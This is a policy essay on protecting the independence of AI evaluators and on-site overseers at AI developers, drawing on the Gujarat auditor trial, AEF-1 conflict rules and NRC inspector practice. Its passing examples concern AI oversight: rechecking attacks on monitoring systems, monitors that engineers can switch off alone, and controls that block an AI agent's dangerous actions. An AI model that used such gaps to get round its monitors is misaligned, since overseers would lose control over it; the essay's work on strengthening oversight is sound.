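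### Changing who chooses and pays: the Gujarat trial

The strongest evidence on pay comes from factories in western India. In Gujarat, industrial plants had to have their pollution audited each year by private firms, which the plants themselves chose and paid. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the usual system. The other had four changes:

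- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent technical staff visited a random sample of plants soon afterwards and repeated some of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Plants in that group also cut their pollution, mostly those that had been polluting heavily. Some auditors worked in both groups, and they reported more honestly under the new system, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

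Every plant in the second group received random assignment, central payment and rechecking together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. Only the bonus for accuracy was introduced separately, and comparing the first year with the second gives only a rough idea of its effect because auditors were also gaining experience. Random assignment also broke up existing pairings of plant and auditor, so some of the benefit may have come from the change of auditor. The trial did not test paying auditors from a central fund while letting each company keep choosing its own.

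AI evaluators also make judgements that are harder to recheck than a pollution reading, such as whether a developer's managers take warnings seriously. A second team can more easily recheck a technical result, for example by repeating an attack on a monitoring system.

### The evaluators' own standard

*AEF-1* (2025), the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, sets rules on conflicts of interest. Under the standard, the company being evaluated must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and evaluators must clearly disclose potential conflicts. People who hold shares directly in that company, or whose immediate family members do, should not take part. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues endorse this last rule in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). METR staff contributed to the standard, according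 to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), and the Forum lists METR, Transluce and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio among the standard's early adopters.

AEF-1 also has a checklist that asks whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously" work for the company or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman objects to the word "simultaneously". Someone who left the company last month, or who has an offer from it, can answer no. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months.

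The gap has already affected two METR reports. One evaluator on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded "No". An economist who had left OpenAI for METR worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the earlier job did not appear in that report's checklist.

The standard's general duty to disclose potential conflicts clearly covers talks about a job, and Bak-Coleman knew about the talks at Anthropic because METR had publicly disclosed them. Two more questions would fix the checklist, one about work in the past few years and one about current job talks or offers. But disclosure only warns the reader, so an overseer in talks with the host should also stop working on the assessment, as an accountant would. A team with two people on each subject could continue without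 them.

The dispute began with a broader argument about money. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced links among AI companies, their wealthy investors, charities those investors support, and the forum's 12 member organisations. Staff move among all of them. People involved in the forum responded by pointing to AEF-1, and the criticisms of the checklist followed on 3 December.

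A donor who would lose a fortune if a developer's value fell has an interest in what evaluators say about that developer, and replacing an overseer every two years does not remove that interest. Shared funders do not prove that anybody softened a finding, however. Many of these donors give money because they worry about AI, and their grants let evaluators refuse payment from developers. Under METR's own policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would have materially less trust in the assessment. Evaluators could apply that test to their main donors as well as their staff, and publish any stakes in AI companies that they know those donors hold.

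### When the host might buy the overseer

A developer can also try to buy the whole organisation that assesses it. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell.

That refusal counts in Goodfire's favour. Still, an offer of that size gives every shareholder in an assessor a reason to stay on good terms with the possible buyer, and a ban on individual employment would not stop the company from being sold. Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but, as Bak-Coleman notes, would not rule out the assessment for that reason alone.

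Contracts could prevent a host from buying or investing in an assessor during the work and for a year or two afterwards, and require the assessor to disclose any approach about a sale or investment. The ban would make it harder for companies like Goodfire to raise money, since a sale to a large developer is one way their investors might profit. Nonprofits have no shares to sell, but a developer can hire most of a nonprofit's team one by one, so nonprofits need the employment bar more.

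An evaluator's other business with a developer creates a similar pressure, even without a sale. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators should not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. They compare the present evaluation market with the credit rating market before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities and could go to another agency if they disliked a rating.

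### The need to be invited back

Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer needs the developer's permission to return. Bak-Coleman argues in a second article that AEF-1 cannot deal with the pressure this creates.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows how much a host can control what an assessor publishes. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the removals, listed what it could and could not discuss, and published its main conclusions about risk. An organisation worried about its next invitation would have been tempted to say less. Readers still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

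Short agreements make the problem worse because they come up for renewal more often. An organisation on six-month contracts faces ten renewal decisions in five years, compared with a single decision under a five-year contract. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) recommends that the terms of access, its duration and its renewal be in writing and last several years.

A single term with no renewal would go further, because the evaluator could not win another contract by writing a lenient report. The US Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, serves one 15-year term and cannot be reappointed. But an AI evaluator with a single long term would take all its knowledge of the site with it when the term ended, a drawback shared by compulsory changes of audit firm. It would also be hard to remove if its work was poor, so somebody other than the host would need the power to end the agreement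 early for stated reasons.

### Pressure from the overseer's own government

Public officials do not need a developer's invitation, but they answer to politicians. On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at a US government AI centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) identifies the centre as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department. The request creates a channel through which someone could ask for a finding to be changed without leaving a record, though it does not show that anyone changed one.

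A government may press overseers to protect a company it sees as a national asset or to punish one that has criticised it. Rotation offers little protection against this pressure, and an administration could misuse it by presenting an overseer's removal as part of the schedule. Fixed terms help if nobody can end them early without publishing a reason. Sending findings to the legislature and the executive at the same time also helps.

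The International Atomic Energy Agency's statute forbids staff to seek or receive instructions from anyone outside the agency. An American AI inspectorate could adopt a version that required officials to record any outside request about a particular developer. The rule would cost almost nothing, but a White House could ignore it unless Congress made it law.

### What the remedies cost

A two-year schedule at six developers takes about 59 people. If each costs $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, the total is about $30 million a year, or $5 million per developer. OpenAI's reported $5 billion interest in Goodfire is more than 160 times that annual total.

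| Remedy | Pressure it reduces | Main cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping aside during job talks | A job at the host | A gap in the team | Hopes that nobody has voiced |
| One-year bar with pay | A job at the host | About $2 million a year | A patient host and a patient overseer |
| Pooled funding | Payment by one developer | Administration, and a law if it is compulsory | The developers' joint influence over the fund |
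| Assignment by a third party | Choice of a lenient evaluator | A poorer match of skills, and the host's resistance | The assigning body's own biases |
| Guaranteed access for several years | The next invitation | Difficulty in removing a weak evaluator | The renewal decision at the end |

**Longer bars with compensation.** On that schedule, 18 people finish a term each year. Most would then spend a year at their own organisation, which pays them anyway. If six of them left instead, paying each a year's salary of $300,000 would cost $1.8 million, or about 6% of the budget, and a two-year bar would cost twice that. The salary would not match a developer's offer, and two years away from the leading developers could harm a researcher's career, so losing recruits would probably be a bigger drawback of the longer bar than the expense. A one-year bar that covers only the host is easier to defend.

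**Pooled funding.** Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund that collects fees from AI companies and selects, assigns and pays the evaluators. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would help govern it. The fund would reserve part of the money for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block. One of their models is the PCAOB, which collects legally required fees from listed companies.

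A voluntary pool would be quicker to set up. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. But companies could stop paying. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts, has the same problem. Kalkar and colleagues point out that an irrevocable trust holds the board's money, but the board still relies on Meta to add more. Companies can sometimes bargain even over compulsory fees. American drug companies pay fees that support the FDA's reviews of their products, and Congress renews the fees every five years after the agency negotiates with the industry.

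**Assignment by a third party.** In Gujarat one auditor could replace another fairly easily. AI evaluators differ much more, and sending an organisation that specialises in testing models for scheming to examine network security would waste time. An assigning body could therefore choose at random among the two or three organisations qualified for each subject. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* proposes one body to accredit and fund evaluators, and that body could also assign them. Kalkar and colleagues would have one body decide who is qualified and another hand out the contracts.

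American state laws do not go this far. In Illinois, the developer hires its own auditor. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets the state designate independent verification organisations but does not require developers to use one.

Guaranteed access needs no new institution and little money, so developers and evaluators could write it into their next agreements. It would also make the other remedies more useful, because even a well-funded evaluator that nobody can bribe has no leverage if the developer can shut it out. Developers may resist a long commitment to an organisation they have worked with for only a few weeks. The two sides could start with a six-month agreement, followed by a guaranteed term of two or three years unless an outside body finds a stated reason to refuse. This would give both sides a trial without leaving the decision to the developer alone.

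## Checking whether an overseer is still independent

When NRC staff recommended letting resident inspectors stay for ten years, they concluded that the agency had enough safeguards to detect any loss of objectivity, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025). If the safeguards can reliably detect such a loss, a fixed limit matters less, because managers can remove inspectors who lose their independence and keep the others.

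### What supervisors look for

GAO's 1983 study *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation* reprints the NRC's manual chapter on inspector objectivity, which describes objective inspectors as "free from both partiality and antagonism" towards the plant's operator and its employees. Because the standard also rules out antagonism, inspectors can't prove their independence by being hostile.

Supervisors had to judge patterns of behaviour instead of single events, and to allow for an inspector's experience, expertise and time at the site. Signs of a problem included:

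- relying on what the operator said without checking it
- using extreme language about the operator, or reacting defensively on its behalf to NRC policy
- leaving out facts that supported a safety concern, or facts that made one less serious
- unexplained changes in the number or severity of violations while the plant's performance seemed the same

The chapter treated an inspector's use of words like "my" and "we" as trivial.

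Unchecked reliance on the operator is probably the most useful of these signs, because a supervisor can look for it in the inspector's files. Language is less reliable, since a captured inspector may still write in a neutral tone and bluntness may only reflect temperament.

Some of the other criteria measured loyalty to the NRC more than independence from the operator. Supervisors were to view an inspector favorably for generally agreeing with regional managers about how serious an event was, and for supporting their final decisions. The two FAA inspectors who exposed the lapses at Southwest Airlines might have scored badly on this, because their own office had accepted the airline's assurances. But the chapter did allow inspectors to support a solution that the operator also wanted, as long as the technical data justified it.

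The current chapter, IMC 0102, dates from March 2025, and the NRC (2026) still listed that version in late August. The chapter keeps the old definition almost word for word but replaces the list of patterns with nine questions for supervisors. Supervisors consider, for example, whether the inspector independently verifies information when appropriate, gives a balanced account of the plant, and supports findings with facts. They must watch each inspector at work at least once a year where practicable, and record the inspector's objectivity in the annual performance review. They may also consider disagreements that have technical merit, which gives a dissenting inspector some protection.

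The NRC also expects supervisors to tour the plant and consider how well the inspector has described it. This is a better test than an interview, because the supervisor can compare the inspector's reports with the plant itself. But a short tour will mostly reveal visible problems.

The new chapter has two weaknesses as a check for capture. Its nine questions no longer mention unexplained changes in enforcement, and it bars inspectors from tracking or charting minor issues. An inspector who is growing more tolerant may well start by ignoring minor faults, so the ban removes some of the data that could reveal the change.

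Senior managers must also ask the operator for feedback about the NRC's work, and confirm that any complaints are valid before acting on them. Feedback can expose an inspector who is rude, careless or hostile, but it is much less likely to expose a lenient one, because few companies will complain about leniency. Inspectors who know that their managers will ask the plant about them also have a reason to avoid conflict with it.

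### Other measures during a stay

By 1983, some NRC regional offices had gone beyond the standard checks, for instance by having supervisors visit monthly instead of quarterly. The table compares those offices' measures with the current ones and with the outside review that Charnock and colleagues propose for AI evaluators.

| Measure | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| New supervisor every three years | Excuses that the previous supervisor had come to accept | Problems the overseer never mentions |
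| Monthly supervisor visits | Differences between the site and the overseer's reports | Faults that take more than a short visit to find |
| Occasional two-week postings elsewhere | Standards that have slipped without the overseer noticing | Bad practices common to both sites |
| At least one week a year at another site | The most obvious differences between sites | Differences that take longer to see |
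| Two overseers per site | One person's blind spots or favours | Habits that both have picked up |
| Review of findings by colleagues outside the host | Weak reasoning and softened conclusions | Concerns that never became findings |

**Visits to other sites.** Most of the 21 residents GAO interviewed liked the idea of temporary postings. One said that seeing other plants helps inspectors judge whether a plant is clean enough. Another suggested that residents travel from their own plant to inspect several others.

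The NRC currently requires resident inspectors to spend only a week a year at another site. Its June 2026 rules for fuel plants let them spend that week at a reactor if their supervisor agrees, which is easier to arrange but gives a less direct comparison.

These visits are meant to refresh the visiting inspector's judgement, but they don't show anyone else whether it has changed. To check, the visitor and the local inspector could assess the same system separately before comparing notes. If the visitor accepts faults that the local inspector would report, and does so on two visits in a row, the visitor's supervisor has something specific to discuss with them.

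The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still plans to keep at least two resident inspectors at each site, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Suppose each overseer misses a certain kind of fault 20% of the time. If their judgements are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. But two people who share an office and hear the same explanations from the same managers will tend to miss the same things, and if they always do, both will miss the fault 20% of the time. Different arrival dates and professional backgrounds should help keep their judgements independent.

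**Checks on managers.** Most of these measures rely on an independent supervisor, but supervisors can also be too close to the industry. In August 2019, while the NRC was studying a type of electrical fault that can cause fires, its managers met privately with outside stakeholders. The stakeholders asked the NRC to stop its tests, and a manager stopped them the same day.

The manager agreed with their concerns about the test procedures, but the agency later ran the tests under essentially the same procedures, duplicating about $377,000 in costs. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that undocumented contacts had influenced the decision. No check on resident inspectors would have caught this, so managers who deal with a host should record their contacts too.

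The Inspector General also investigated a complaint that a supervisor had suppressed inspectors' findings, but did not substantiate it. The supervisor had disagreed with at least one inspector but had sometimes later accepted the inspector's view. Keeping a written record of such disagreements protects both inspectors who are ignored and supervisors who act fairly.

### The NRC's red rating for objectivity

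The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metrics and Data Trending* (2023) defines a measure called "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience", which counts the resident posts whose holders did not spend at least a week that year inspecting at another site. Up to three such posts earn a green rating, four or five a yellow, and six or more a red. The NRC has about 119 residents, so the rating can be red even when 95% of them complied. A post counts as compliant in any year when a new inspector arrives, even if the newcomer visits no other site.

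The measure was red for 2025. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, blames the government shutdown in the last quarter of the year, sees no negative trend and expects a green rating for 2026. This is plausible, since the measure was green for 2024, when Aird (2025) reported only one yellow rating among 17 measures, for site staffing. The shutdown also affected the ratings for completing inspections and issuing reports on time.

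The red rating is therefore very weak evidence about whether residents became less independent in 2025, and a green one would be no better. An inspector can spend a week at another plant and come back just as attached to the first, while one who misses the trip because of a shutdown may be entirely objective.

A companion measure, which stayed green in 2025, tracks whether managers carried out the yearly objectivity reviews, but not what the reviews found. The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metrics* (2017) also included a count of residents who had exceeded the seven-year limit without an extension, but the 2023 version leaves it out. All three measures show whether the agency followed its own procedures, much like the OCC's count of examiners who rotated on time.

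### What a fall in findings can show

Counting an overseer's findings looks like a more direct test, but chance has a large effect on small numbers. Suppose an overseer reports 20 faults in the first year and 14 in the second. If faults turn up independently of one another, the number found in a year follows roughly a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its average. The variance of the difference between two years is the sum of the two variances. Using the observed counts as estimates, its standard deviation is

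√(20 + 14) = √34 ≈ 5.8

The fall of six is about one standard deviation, so even if nothing had changed, two yearly counts would differ by six or more about a third of the time.

A fall of two standard deviations, from 20 findings to nine or fewer, would be harder to dismiss as chance. If the yearly averages really were 20 and then 14, reaching that threshold would take about four years at each rate (80 findings against 56, a difference of 24 with a standard deviation of 11.7). The total of eight years is far longer than the two or three years suggested for an overseer's stay at an AI developer.

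A fall in findings that is too large to be chance may have causes other than a loss of independence. The host may have fixed its worst problems, perhaps because of the overseer's first report. The overseer may have moved on to a harder subject where each finding takes longer. The rules may also have changed. According to Morgan Lewis, the NRC began in 2025 to steer inspectors towards the minimum number of samples for each inspection procedure. Aird adds that staff proposed new criteria for deciding which faults are more than minor. Either change could reduce findings across the country without making any inspector less independent.

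A steady count can be just as misleading. If a host doubles the number of AI agents it runs and the overseer still reports 20 faults, the overseer may be missing more than before. If managers reward high counts, overseers will report more trivial faults.

One NRC measure pushes in the opposite direction by counting the findings that the agency withdraws, including after a dispute with the operator. Six or more in a year result in a red rating. This discourages careless accusations, but an inspector can also avoid withdrawals by reporting nothing contentious.

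### Blind review of closed concerns

Capture is most likely to show in the concerns an overseer decides not to pursue. The NRC has independent auditors check whether its ratings of potentially serious findings are justified. But that audit starts from findings that someone has raised, so it misses any concern that an inspector quietly dropped.

A second review could cover the dropped concerns as well. It would work as follows:

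1. The overseer records every concern, the evidence for and against it, and whether they reported it or closed it.
2. Someone else draws a random sample of closed concerns and mixes in some that the overseer reported.
3. A reviewer who does not work at the host receives the evidence for each one, without the overseer's name, decision or reasons, and decides whether to pursue it.
4. The reviewer then sees the original decision, and the overseer explains any disagreement.

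The reviewer must decide without seeing the overseer's conclusion, because a confident explanation from a respected colleague is easy to accept. Mixing in reported concerns stops the reviewer from assuming that every case is a suspected mistake. It also shows whether the overseer errs in both directions or mostly in the host's favour.

Suppose the reviewer would have pursued three of 30 concerns that an overseer closed in the first six months, and 12 of 30 closed in the second year. If the overseer's judgement had not changed, a gap at least this large would arise less than 2% of the time. This is much stronger evidence than the fall from 20 findings to 14, because it depends less on the number of faults at the host and more on the quality of each decision. The same reviewer should assess both sets, mixed in random order, so that a change in the reviewer's standards does not distort the comparison.

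Reviewing 60 concerns at two hours each takes 15 working days, or about 3% of an overseer's two-year term. Many overseers will not close 60 concerns in that time. With only 10 or 15, the statistics will be inconclusive, but the overseer's explanations may still reveal a problem.

The evidence for this design is indirect. Independent rechecking was part of the reform that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest, but the trial did not isolate its effect, and those auditors were taking physical measurements. Blind review also depends on what the overseer writes down. An overseer who no longer notices a problem will not record it, and a dishonest one can leave out the worst evidence. The organisation should therefore have a newcomer examine one system from scratch each year and compare the newcomer's concerns with the overseer's log.

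### A review for an AI developer

**What to record from the first day.** A review in the second year needs something to compare with, and nobody can reconstruct an overseer's early judgements reliably afterwards. Besides the log of concerns, three things are worth recording:

- what the overseer thought of an important practice before hearing the host's explanation
- whether each important fact came from the host's staff or from the overseer's own check
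- anything that surprised the overseer in the first month

The list of surprises is an easy test for habituation. Suppose an overseer notes in the first week that engineers can switch off a monitor without a second person's approval. A year later, a reviewer asks why this is no longer on the overseer's list of concerns. The host may have changed the rule, or the overseer may have found another safeguard that covers the gap. If the overseer can point to neither, they have probably got used to the problem.

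**Who reads the records.** The reader should be someone at the sending organisation who neither supervises the overseer nor negotiates access with the host. Where possible, a reviewer from another organisation should assess part of the sample, because the overseer's colleagues may share their blind spots. The host should not see the results for individual overseers, since it could use them to work out whom to keep.

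Much of the evidence may have to stay in the host's offices, so reviewers could go there for a few days each quarter. Charnock and colleagues recommend public reports at least quarterly, and the visits could take place before those reports come out. The reviewers' access agreement should cover closed concerns as well as published findings. Otherwise, the host could limit the review to conclusions it already knows about.

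**What prompts a closer look.** No single sign proves that an overseer has lost independence. Any of these would justify examining more of their work:

- Reviewers would have pursued many more of the overseer's recent closed concerns than early ones.
- The overseer checks a much smaller share of the host's claims than before.
- Someone else finds a serious fault that the overseer had enough evidence to identify.
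- The host presses for an extension for this overseer but not for others.
- Reviewers would have dropped many of the concerns that the overseer reported, which may indicate antagonism.

Each may have an innocent explanation. An overseer who has learned which engineers are reliable may need fewer checks, and a host may want to keep someone because they are good at the job.

In its old chapter, the NRC told supervisors to start by counselling an inspector whose objectivity seemed to be slipping. Counselling is a sensible first step for AI overseers too, since a captured overseer may not realise they have been captured. If the pattern continues, the organisation can assign a second person to the same subject or move the overseer to a different one. If that also fails, or if the overseer has hidden evidence, the organisation should end the assignment and give its reasons in writing.

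Good results from blind review and a newcomer's fresh examination can support an extension. A record of completed site visits and yearly appraisals is not enough. Whoever decides on the extension should see the individual results from the whole stay, because an average can hide a decline in the last six months.

A review like this could penalise overseers who rightly agree with the host, and so teach them to disagree for show. Reviewers should therefore judge how an overseer reached a conclusion, not how often the overseer sided with the host, and should use only the evidence available at the time. Nobody should set a target for disagreements. The organisation should also keep the results out of decisions about pay, unlike the NRC, which records objectivity in its performance reviews.

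Suppose an overseer closes a concern about an AI agent's permissions because a separate control blocks the dangerous action, but the blind reviewer would have pursued the concern. The overseer then produces a test, run the same week as the decision, in which the control worked all ten times. The reviewer should record the decision as sound and ask the overseer to log such tests in future.
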